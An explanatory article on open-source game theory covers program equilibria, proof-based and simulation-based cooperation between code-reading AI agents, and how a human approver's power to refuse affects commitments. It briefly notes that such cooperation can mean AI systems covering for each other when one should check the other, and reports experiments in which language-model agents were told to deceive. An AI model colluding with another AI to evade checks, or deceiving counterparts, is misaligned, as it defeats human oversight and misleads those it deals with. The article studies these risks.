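# Human approvers and conditional cooperation between AI systems that can read each other's code

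## Programs that read each other, and what a human approver changes

Open-source game theory studies games in which each player acts through a computer program that can read the other programs' source code before choosing what to do. In ordinary game theory, a player knows the other side's options and interests but has to infer how it will decide. A player who can also read the other side's decision rule can make cooperation depend on that rule, which can stabilize agreements that would otherwise fail. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace the idea to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed it for games in general in 2004.

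Software agents now shop, negotiate and manage money for people and firms, so two of them may well meet with their code open to each other. But many of these agents can act only after a person approves the action they have chosen. The other side can read all of an agent's code and still not know whether that person will approve, because the person has no code to read. This uncertainty may spoil an agreement between the agents, but it may also protect the agent from an opponent that has worked out exactly how to exploit it.

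### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously, and only once, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from the experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
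|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, it gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so a player can choose it without predicting the other's choice. Game theorists say that defection dominates. Both players follow this reasoning and get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting.

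With these particular numbers there is a shorter description. Cooperating costs the cooperator 1 and hands the other player 3.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to allocate. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both give to the climate, each fund counts 40,000 units, and if both clean their own streets, each counts 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it counts 20,000 and the other counts 50,000. Each fund does better by cleaning its streets whatever the other does, so both clean their streets. If the funds met repeatedly, the threat of retaliation might keep both giving to the climate, but these are their final dollars.

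"Cooperate" is only the name of an action here. Two firms that keep their prices high together are cooperating in this sense, and so are two AI systems that cover for each other when one is supposed to check the other. Duclaux and colleagues study the game mainly to learn when such collusion would arise.

### Handing in programs instead of moves

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. A computer runs the programs, each of which can refer to the other's text, and their outputs are the players' moves. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own space closed while the other's is open.

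Tennenholtz drew on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program can therefore compare another program's file with its own. Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Later writers call this program CliqueBot.

He called the stable outcomes of this new game program equilibria. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, where neither owner gains by submitting a different program. The owner is the person or organisation that chooses the program and receives the payoff. Two copies of the exact-copy program qualify. Their texts match, so both cooperate and each owner gets 2. If either owner submits any other program, the texts no longer match and the remaining copy defects. The owner who switched then gets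 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. Neither owner can get 3 by switching, because a program that defects against the exact-copy program must differ from it in at least one character, and any difference makes the exact-copy program defect too.

This is a conditional commitment in its simplest form: a binding rule to cooperate if the other side does, fixed before anyone acts.

Tennenholtz then proved a more general result. In any game, program equilibria can deliver every combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, with or without randomizing, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others were trying to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the owners would reach.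 Duclaux and colleagues studied that question with a library of eight programs, in a simulated population where programs with higher payoffs became more common. With fully readable code, every run they started from a random mix ended in full cooperation, although they warn that the results depend on which programs the library contains.

### Why an exact copy is too much to ask

The copy test checks whether two programs have identical text, so trivial differences can break it, as Oesterheld points out in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One owner might leave an extra space in the file. Or one might write "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes the same rule starting with the case in which they differ. The programs then fail the test and both defect, though both owners wanted to cooperate and wrote rules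 that mean the same thing. Owners who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is much harder for owners who write their programs at different times, for systems that have other work to do. The two charitable funds could hardly manage it, since each fund's AI would contain code for that fund's own causes.

Researchers have since built two sturdier kinds of program. One kind searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call their version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects, and two DUPOCs cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The opponent's cooperation must also be legible, meaning that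 DUPOC can prove it within the length limit. DUPOC defects against an opponent that would have cooperated but whose code is too convoluted to check within that limit.

The other kind of program runs the opponent's code. If two programs both started this way, neither would finish, because each simulation would start another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually reaches the 1% case and cooperates, and each program above it copies that cooperation. An owner who instead submits a program that always defects gets 3 about one time in a hundred and otherwise 0, an average of 0.03, compared with 2 from cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising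 Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see a practical advantage in simulation. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output, but one can still run it.

For a long time, the programs in this literature were short and written by hand by theorists. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, Hammond and colleagues remarked that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. Language models may change that, since they can both read and write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the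 researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. The question was fairly easy, since the answer was yes or no and the opponent always cooperated, but the models still did noticeably worse on programs that involved chance than on those that didn't.

### Adding a person who has to say yes

People can make conditional commitments without computers. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a theorem close to Tennenholtz's with human arrangements in mind, such as a shop's advertisement that it will match any competitor's price, or a contract that binds each side only if the other signs. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma and each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are aggressive towards everyone. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and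 are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Once one spouse has hired a flexible lawyer, the other gets 2 by doing the same and at most 0 by doing anything else. A flexible lawyer works like the exact-copy program, and the arrangement depends on the lawyers knowing each other's types, an assumption that Kalai and colleagues mention only in parentheses.

They also require each commitment to specify a response to every commitment the other side might have made, not to the resulting move. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two players each promise to match the other's move, their promises don't determine whether they both cooperate or both defect.

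Towards the end of the paper, they raise a case that their model does not cover, in which a commitment device only narrows its owner's options and leaves "the real players" to complete the play afterwards. An AI system that has to wait for a person's consent is close to this case.

The approver is the person whose consent an AI system needs before its chosen action takes effect. The program and its approver, treated as one player, make up the approved system, and the owner now chooses both. The other AI system is the counterpart. The programs first read each other, then the approved system's program proposes an action, and the approver consents or refuses before any action takes effect. The counterpart has to decide whether to cooperate with the approved system even though it can read the program but not the approver.

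In a game with two actions, if the program proposes to cooperate and the approver refuses, the approved system defects. This is natural in Tennenholtz's disk-space example, because the other programmer goes without the disk space if nobody releases it, whatever the program proposed. A proposal to defect leaves the approver nothing to refuse, since withholding the space takes no action. The most important property of an approver is therefore the approval rate, the probability that the approver consents to a cooperative action the program proposes.

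Designers are already building this order of events into protocols for online commerce. In AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, when the user is present for a purchase, a shopping agent fills a cart, the merchant creates a signed checkout, and the agent must then request the user's approval before the payment goes ahead. In *CHEQ*, an internet draft, Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) proposed a protocol for people to confirm AI agents' decisions before those decisions take effect. They were concerned about hallucinations, the confident-sounding false outputs that language models sometimes produce.

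A human approver can undermine a conditional commitment. If one of the two exact-copy programs needs a person's approval to act, the texts still match and both programs still choose cooperation. But if the approver refuses, her side gets 3 and the counterpart gets −1, the result that the copy test ruled out when there was no approver. The comparison of the files is still correct, but it no longer determines what the system with the approver will do.

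### Three meanings of "opaque"

Saying that people are opaque and code is not would be an imprecise explanation of this, because "opaque" covers three properties, and an approver can have any of them without the others.

The counterpart cannot read the approver's rule, because there is no code to compare, prove things about or run. Oesterheld says in the interview with Filan that he may have "some vague model" of how another person's brain works, but "there's no source code". People can still be highly predictable. If a clerk has signed every routine order for ten years, a counterpart that knows the record can be nearly sure that the clerk will sign the next one, even without knowing the clerk's reasons. Organisations, at least, can also be more or less readable. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel so thoroughly that each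 becomes, in effect, open source to the other.

A decision can also be hard to predict when the rule behind it is in plain view. Tennenholtz's programs output a probability for each action, so an owner can submit the program "cooperate with probability 0.7". The counterpart can read the whole program and prove everything provable about it, and still be unable to predict which action will follow. The same would be true of an approver who rolled a die in public and refused on a six.

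The last property is the approver's freedom to depart from what the program's text commits the system to. She keeps this freedom even if others can read her reasoning and predict her decisions. An approver who has explained her rule to everyone who asked and followed it for years can still refuse tomorrow. A trustee whose contract obliges him to sign once certain conditions hold has given up most of that freedom, and if the penalty for refusing is heavy enough, it hardly matters that nobody can read his thoughts.

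This distinction matches a standard definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, where an actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action so that it either cannot go back on it or would lose something by doing so. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. An approver's freedom to depart affects whether there is a commitment at all. If she can refuse without loss to anyone on her side, the program is bound but the approved system is not. Her unreadability and unpredictability affect whether others believe she will follow through. She might be thoroughly bound, by law or by her own interests, and the counterpart might have no way to verify it.

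### Two opposed claims

Those who worry about the approver's effect on cooperation hold that she weakens any commitment the program makes. Hammond and colleagues write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such commitments "may only be credible to the extent that a human cannot intervene", and that this gives people a reason to delegate more to AI agents. They give the example of Perimeter, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could not give the order. The threat of retaliation was credible because it did not depend on anyone's decision, but for the same reason there would have been little chance of calling it off. Hammond and colleagues recommend that humans never be wholly out of the loop in high-stakes settings. If the claim about credibility is right, owners who follow that recommendation will lose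 some cooperation they could otherwise have had.

The opposing claim is that the approver protects the system, because a counterpart that can read a program in full can also plan against it. The same survey mentions that an agent may commit to cooperating inflexibly, which lets others adapt their behavior to exploit it. Its example from outside AI is the "Endless Shrimp" deal that some have blamed for the bankruptcy of the restaurant chain Red Lobster. An AI agent whose code accepts every offer above a certain figure can be exploited in the same way, since the counterpart can look up the figure and offer a penny more. If a person must approve the deal, the counterpart cannot be certain that this offer will be accepted.

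How much protection a system needs depends on its program. A program that cooperates with everybody loses 1 whenever its counterpart defects, and an approver who foresaw the defection and refused would save the owner that loss. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so a counterpart that has read all of its code can do no better than to cooperate in a way DUPOC can verify. Within the Prisoner's Dilemma, then, the case for keeping something hidden looks weak when the program already cooperates only with programs that cooperate back. The case looks stronger in bargaining, where a player who knows exactly what the other side will accept also knows how little it needs to give.

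The two claims can also both be true, because they depend on different properties. The damage to commitment seems to come chiefly from the approver's freedom to refuse, and the protection from the difficulty of predicting her. An approver who had to follow the result of a public lottery would be hard to predict but not free to refuse. Both claims also depend on the approver exercising some judgement of her own, which people in that position do not always do. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system, and they trusted it. A counterpart facing approvers like these could treat the program almost as if it acted alone.

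## What a program can prove about a system that waits for approval

DUPOC is a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent needs a person's approval before it acts, DUPOC also has to prove something about that person, but its only input is code.

### Cooperating only on proof

In outline, the program is a few lines long. The number k limits the length of the proofs it considers.

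```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's code:
    look for a proof, at most k characters long,
        that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)
    if there is one, cooperate
    if there is none, defect
```

DUPOC searches by brute force. It goes through every text of up to k characters in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker, a routine that decides whether the text is a valid proof of the statement. The limit k matters because even proofs of trivial facts need some length. A proof that an always-defecting program will defect does not fit in 10 characters, though Critch and colleagues think a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, would be plenty.

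DUPOC is unexploitable because the checker is sound, meaning it accepts only proofs of true statements. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate and DUPOC never gets the payoff of −1. Against a program that always defects, the statement DUPOC needs to prove is false, so no proof exists and DUPOC defects however large k is.

DUPOC defects even against a cooperative program if that program's code is too tangled, so Critch and colleagues describe it as rewarding legible cooperation. It also cooperates with programs that always cooperate with legible cooperators, which gives an owner who expects to meet DUPOCs two reasons to write clear code. In the library of eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, DUPOC was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chose it with a probability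 of at least 1/9 in all of them.

### Why two copies cooperate

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other once k is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Such a proof would seem to need an endless series of proofs nested inside it, which could not fit in k characters. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

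The explanation is Löb's theorem. For any statement P, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself. A proof system cannot prove this condition for every statement, only for those it can prove anyway. Two DUPOCs meet the condition because a proof that they will cooperate would make them cooperate. Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy.

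Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, while a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch therefore proved a bounded version. Let p[k] be the statement "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate", and let □ₖp[k] mean that p[k] has a proof of at most k characters. Suppose the system can prove, for all k above some number, that

□ₖp[k] → p[k].

Then it can prove p[k] for every k above some threshold. A single proof of fixed length covers all these values, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. For large k, the whole proof fits easily within the limit, so the search finds it. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are large enough.

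Critch and colleagues also give the argument in words, and it comes to four steps:

1. Write a sentence that refers to itself: "If the programs can verify this sentence, both will cooperate." Call it Ψ. A standard theorem of logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. Suppose the programs can verify Ψ. They can then also verify that they have done so, and from Ψ it follows that both will cooperate. A proof of Ψ can therefore be extended into a proof of mutual cooperation.
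3. Now look at the code. A DUPOC that finds a proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate. So if the programs can verify Ψ, both will cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ states, so Ψ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a proof of Ψ that the programs can check. They can therefore verify Ψ, and both cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues have since rebuilt the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They did not run the programs, because an exhaustive search would take too long to be practical. The theorem holds whatever order the programs search in, and Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOCs that tried this proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

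### The step that fails when a person must consent

Suppose one of the two copies now has an approver, and the counterpart is a DUPOC without one. The result depends on what the counterpart tries to prove. If it searches only for a proof that the other program will propose cooperation, all four steps hold and the counterpart cooperates. But if the approver then refuses, the counterpart gets −1, as it did with the exact-copy programs.

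To stay unexploitable, the counterpart has to prove that the approved system cooperates, meaning that the program proposes cooperation and the approver consents. Step 3 then fails because nothing in the code connects a proof to the approver's decision. A proof that both sides will cooperate makes the counterpart cooperate and the program propose cooperation, but it does not make the approver consent. Verifying Ψ no longer guarantees cooperation, so Ψ stays unproved and step 4 never starts.

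Anything the counterpart can prove from the code alone must hold for every possible approver, including one who refuses everything. With that approver, the statement "the approved system cooperates" is false, and a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. So the counterpart finds no proof of any length, and it defects.

This also leads the approved system's program to propose defecting. It looks for a proof that the counterpart will cooperate and finds none, because the counterpart will defect. The approver therefore never receives a proposal to cooperate, and both owners get 0 instead of 2, even if she would have consented every time. Like the program with tangled code, such an approver would cooperate, but a DUPOC can't prove it.

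Other routes to cooperation have the same difficulty. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Oesterheld explains to Filan that it is easy to see why two copies of this program cooperate, because both halves of the sentence are the same claim. If one side needs a person's approval, the halves differ, since one is about a program and the other is about a program and a person. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a simpler result, Payor's lemma, which makes the proofs about three times more efficient. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, a group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy, meaning that it would cooperate if its cooperation were verified. A group cannot verify this if its approver is free to refuse.

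An approver who can only refuse blocks the self-fulfilling proof of cooperation but not the self-fulfilling proof of defection. Critch and colleagues also studied CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It seems friendlier than DUPOC, but two copies defect against each other, by the same theorem with the actions swapped. They still do if one copy has an approver, because a proof that both sides will defect makes the counterpart defect and makes the program propose defection, which the approver cannot change to cooperation.

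Writing down the approver's full rule might not be enough either. Many approvers consent unless they find a problem, so a counterpart would have to prove that the approver will find none. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a program with a similar structure, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is one particular program. This program cooperates with DUPOC only because its search fails. To rely on that cooperation, DUPOC would need a proof of at most k characters that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether such a short proof exists is related to an open problem in logic.

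### Assuming that the approver will consent

The counterpart can recover its proof by assuming that the approver consents to any cooperative proposal the approved system's program makes. Step 3 then holds again, because a proof of mutual cooperation leads the program to propose cooperation, and the approver is assumed to consent. The counterpart therefore finds its proof and cooperates. The program does not need this assumption itself. It only has to prove that the counterpart will find a proof using the assumption, which is a fact about code. It then proposes cooperation, and the approver can accept or reject the proposal.

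But the counterpart's guarantee is now weaker, because its conclusion is certain to be true only if the premise is true. If the approver consents, both owners get 2. If she refuses, the counterpart gets −1, even though its reasoning was valid. The counterpart bears all of this risk. The approved system remains unexploitable because its own program does not rely on any assumption about a person.

The payoffs also give some reason to doubt the premise. An approver who has followed the proofs knows the counterpart will cooperate, and refusing would then give the approver's side 3 instead of 2.

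Duclaux and colleagues found a similar loss of protection when they made DUPOC uncertain about its opponent's program instead of adding a person. Their modified version receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It runs a proof search on every candidate and cooperates if the total probability of those that pass is high enough. Each proof is still sound, but the program is "no longer unexploitable", because the real opponent may not be one of the candidates that passed. A counterpart may likewise reason correctly from its premise about the approver and then meet one who behaves differently.

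The narrower premise "she will consent to this proposal on these terms" is safer than "she always consents" because it claims much less, and it is still enough for the proof. Support for either premise has to come from outside the code, whether from a contract, her record, or something like the signed "cooperative affidavit" that Critch and colleagues sketch for institutions.

### Settling for a probability

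A counterpart might accept a good chance of cooperation. Critch and colleagues define a probabilistic DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q; otherwise it defects.

By the same bounded theorem, two copies succeed in their searches when k is large. Each copy then fails to cooperate with probability 1 − q, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 2(1 − q). For q of 0.5 or more, both therefore cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. The probability is exactly 2q − 1 if the two never fail on the same occasion, and q² if their random draws are independent.

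The table works this out for two values of q, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from before.

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, worst case | 80% | 20% |
| Both cooperate, independent draws | 81% | 36% |
| A given side cooperates alone, independent draws | 9% | 24% |
| Average payoff to each side | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Whether the draws are independent hardly matters at 0.9 but matters a great deal at 0.6. Each side gains 3 whenever the other cooperates and loses 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so the average payoff is 2q with or without independence, and it falls fairly gently as q falls. But the strict guarantee against exploitation is gone, because each side sometimes cooperates while the other defects.

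If a program always proposes cooperation and its approver consents nine times in ten, the approved system cooperates as often as a probabilistic DUPOC with q = 0.9 would. A counterpart can prove the probabilistic DUPOC's probability from its code, which contains an instruction to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperate if it is no greater than q. No such instruction exists for the approver, so the counterpart can't tell from the source code whether the probability of approval is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1. It has to rely on evidence about a person, such as measured approval rates or a known penalty for refusing, and that evidence can mislead.

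Overestimating the approval rate hurts the counterpart and benefits the approved system's owner. Suppose the counterpart believes the rate is 0.9 and cooperates with that probability, while the true rate is 0.6. The counterpart's average payoff is 3 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.9, half of what it expected. The owner gets 3 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 2.1, more than the 1.8 it would get if the approver really consented 90% of the time. The owner therefore has a motive to make the approver seem more likely to consent than she is.

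The theorem also requires programs that prove exact statements about probabilities, so the DUPOC result doesn't automatically apply to a counterpart that has only a strong but uncertain belief about an approver. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Löb's theorem fails in theories that assign probabilities to logical statements and to their own judgements about them, and discusses a probabilistic form of Payor's lemma as a possible replacement.

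### Running the other side's code

In a conversation with Filan, Oesterheld wonders how many real programs anyone can prove things about. His own program avoids the problem. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld likens it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the players meet only once, and the earlier rounds take place inside the simulation. When two copies of the program meet and ε is 1%, the simulations nest about 99 deep on average.

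The owners don't need to agree on a method for their programs to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines how simulating programs fare against proof-based ones. Oesterheld told Filan that the two kinds cooperate because the simulating program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent. A proof-based program can therefore easily prove "if I cooperate, it cooperates", which is all the simpler kind of proof-based program needs to prove in order to cooperate.

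The original program works poorly with more than two players and reacts only to a single simulated move. Cooper and colleagues designed a successor that first draws random numbers to determine which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. In the first round, it acts at once. In any later round, it simulates every program, including itself, in all the earlier rounds and responds to the whole history.

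If all the programs can read one shared stream of random numbers, these successors can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach together, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it down to. Cooper and colleagues proved that without the shared stream, simulation cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's copy test can. They still obtained a general result for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of one contribution from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

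All of this requires being able to run the opponent. A counterpart can simulate a system that needs human approval only until the system makes its proposal and waits for a person, whom the counterpart cannot call as a subroutine. If it asked her instead, with ε at 1% and two simulating programs, it would have to put about fifty hypothetical requests to her for each real one. She would also remember the earlier requests, whereas a program can be rerun from the same starting point with the same random numbers. The method also requires that simulated players cannot tell they are in a simulation, because an approver who knows that a request is hypothetical can consent to it and refuse the real one.

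Cooper and colleagues' work on private randomness suggests how programs that simulate each other might respond to a human approver. In their version with a shared stream of random numbers, a simulated program that consults its own private random numbers returns a marker instead of an action. The programs in their equilibria punish players who produce these markers, because private draws can hide a deviation. An approver's private judgement would look much like a private draw to the other program.

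What the counterpart can do is replace her with a model, for instance a program fitted to her past decisions. This has the same weakness as the added premise, since the simulation is only as good as the model. Even an accurate model causes trouble if it sometimes refuses. Suppose both sides use Oesterheld's program, and every simulation of the approved system includes a stand-in that consents to cooperative proposals with probability q. The counterpart then cooperates with probability b, and the approved system with probability a, where

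b = ε + (1 − ε)a and a = q(ε + (1 − ε)b).

Solving these equations gives the results below. The last column is the average payoff of an owner who submits a program that always defects against the counterpart.

| ε | Counterpart cooperates, q = 0.99 | Counterpart cooperates, q = 0.9 | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 16% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 95% | 67% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 98% | 81% | 0.60 |

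With ε at 1%, an approver who consents nine times in ten reduces the counterpart's cooperation to 16%. This happens because the stand-in decides again at every second level of the nested simulations, and every level above a refusal copies it. Raising ε shortens the chain and restores much of the cooperation, but it also increases what an owner gains by simply defecting. The probabilistic DUPOC does much better with the same approver because it responds to her approval rate rather than to one sampled decision.

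Cooper and colleagues' programs can also respond to how often another player takes an action, because they look at more than one simulated round. In one example, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player, who receives $6 and returns either $2 or $4. Their programs have an equilibrium in which the first player sends the money and the second chooses between those amounts at random, about equally often. Oesterheld's original program has no such equilibrium. A counterpart running one of the newer programs could therefore tolerate occasional refusals from an approver, as long as its model had the refusal rate right.

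### When language models write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write such programs. They also tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour, which depends on how much the model reasons as well as on the code. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, was right about 40% of the time when it answered directly and 80% of the time when it reasoned step by step.

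The researchers used Kimi K2, an open-weight model, for their main experiment. Two agents played ten stages, and in each stage both wrote a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. The programs received each other's code and played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and the history of play. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

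The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents were moderately exploited. In a simulated population where successful types became more common, the plain payoff maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

The agents' programs examined the opponent's source code during play most often in the first stage and far less afterwards. The agents still adapted between stages, and they wrote programs that responded to the history of moves. The researchers used GPT-4o as a judge, and it classified only 9.9% of the programs in the later stages as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

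This is fairly good news for systems with approvers, at least where the two sides meet repeatedly. A program that responds to past moves doesn't need source code for the approver, because the history already reflects what she approved and refused. Such a program doesn't help in a single encounter, which is the case that conditional commitments between programs were meant to solve. The experiment also had no approvers, used one model for all agents, and gave every agent its opponent's full code.

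In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players submit strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. A language model reads both strategies and applies the dictator's to decide which happens. Among nine strategies, the one that always kept the money finished last, and the one that always shared finished second to last. The winner shared if and only if the recipient's strategy would share with it.

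Legibility in this game is a matter of degree. Rewording a strategy ruins cooperation under the exact-copy test but not here, although the judge sometimes misreads a cooperative document. With 60 units at stake, receiving a share was worth about five times what a player gave up by sharing, so a player lost far more by being misread than by sharing one more time than it should have.

An approver could write down her policy in this form, and a counterpart's language model could read it, although a proof search could not use it. Glass argues that people always learn a person's or an organisation's strategy through this sort of investigation, never from a source listing. In his game, though, the model applies the document and the player has no further say, whereas an approver can still refuse.

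## Secret vetoes and when they cancel a commitment

An approver can publish the policy she means to follow for a counterpart to read, but the owner can still privately tell her to refuse before the deal. The program's code and the published policy stay the same, so the counterpart can't notice. Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation, meaning a change in what a player will do that leaves everything its opponent observes unchanged. They proved a theorem about what is left of program equilibrium when players can make such changes.

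### The theorem

In their model, each program receives some information about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. At one extreme, which Tennenholtz studied, the information identifies the opponent exactly. At the other, it is the same for every opponent, so the programs have no information that distinguishes one opponent from another, and the owners might as well choose moves directly.

A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit, any information that program might receive about its opponent, and any action in the game, there is a second program that takes that action when given that information and looks the same to the opponent as the first.

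If both players can deviate undetectably, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which nobody randomizes) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, so the owners gain nothing from letting their programs inspect each other.

To prove this, suppose that in some pure program equilibrium one player's action is not a best reply to the other's. That player could submit a lookalike program that does take the best reply. The opponent's program would receive the same information as before and so act the same way, which would leave the player who switched better off. But nobody can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so each player's action must be a best reply to the other's, which makes the two actions a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is still available,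 because the owners can submit two programs that take those actions regardless of the information they receive.

This argument does not apply to the exact-copy program, because any change to the file made it defect. With full information, only one program has each appearance, and an undetectable deviation in a two-action game requires at least two programs that look the same. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated the cases in between, but the theorem depends on whether the information changes when the behavior does, not on how much information the programs have overall.

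### Applying it to an approver

The "program" in the theorem has to be the whole approved system, both the code and whatever the owner has told the approver. The counterpart sees only the code, so any code that proposes cooperation could belong to at least two systems that it cannot tell apart, one whose approver will sign and one whose approver will refuse.

An approver who can only refuse does not quite meet the definition, which requires that the owner be able to obtain any action. She can turn a proposal to cooperate into defection, but not the reverse. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the proof uses only the switch to the best reply, which in that game is always to defect.

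A secret veto does not threaten a commitment if cooperating means holding back. Suppose two firms' programs have agreed to stay out of each other's markets. To break the agreement, a program would have to propose entering the other's market in code its counterpart can read. The approver could block that entry but could not initiate one.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved a version for the case in which only one player can deviate undetectably. Then only that player's action has to be a best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a system with a secretly instructed approver therefore defects in every pure program equilibrium. The other system would get −1 by cooperating and can guarantee itself 0 by always defecting, so it defects too, even if its own code is completely open.

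In other games an approver does less damage, and the effect can depend heavily on which side has one. Suppose a seller's program chooses between supplying good and shoddy goods while a buyer's program decides whether to buy. Shoddy goods are cheaper to supply, and the buyer wants only good ones. If neither program can read the other, the seller has no reason to supply good ones, so the buyer stays away. If the buyer's program can read the seller's, it can refuse to buy unless the seller's code supplies good ones, and both sides profit. An approver on the buyer's side does no harm, because a buyer who is getting good products has no reason to refuse them. An approver on the seller's side ruins the deal if she can secretly block the good products and let shoddy ones go out instead.

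This is somewhat reassuring about shopping agents under a protocol like AP2, where the approver is the buyer.

### What a refusal does to the other side

We can calculate the size of the temptation. Suppose both programs propose to cooperate, and the approvers then decide independently. The first owner's approver consents with probability a, and the second owner's with probability b. If an approver refuses, her side defects and the other side's action does not change. The first owner then faces four possible outcomes.

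| Who consents | Probability | First owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both approvers | ab | 2 |
| Only the first owner's approver | a(1 − b) | −1 |
| Only the other approver | (1 − a)b | 3 |
| Neither | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0 |

Multiplying and adding gives

2ab − a(1 − b) + 3(1 − a)b = 3b − a.

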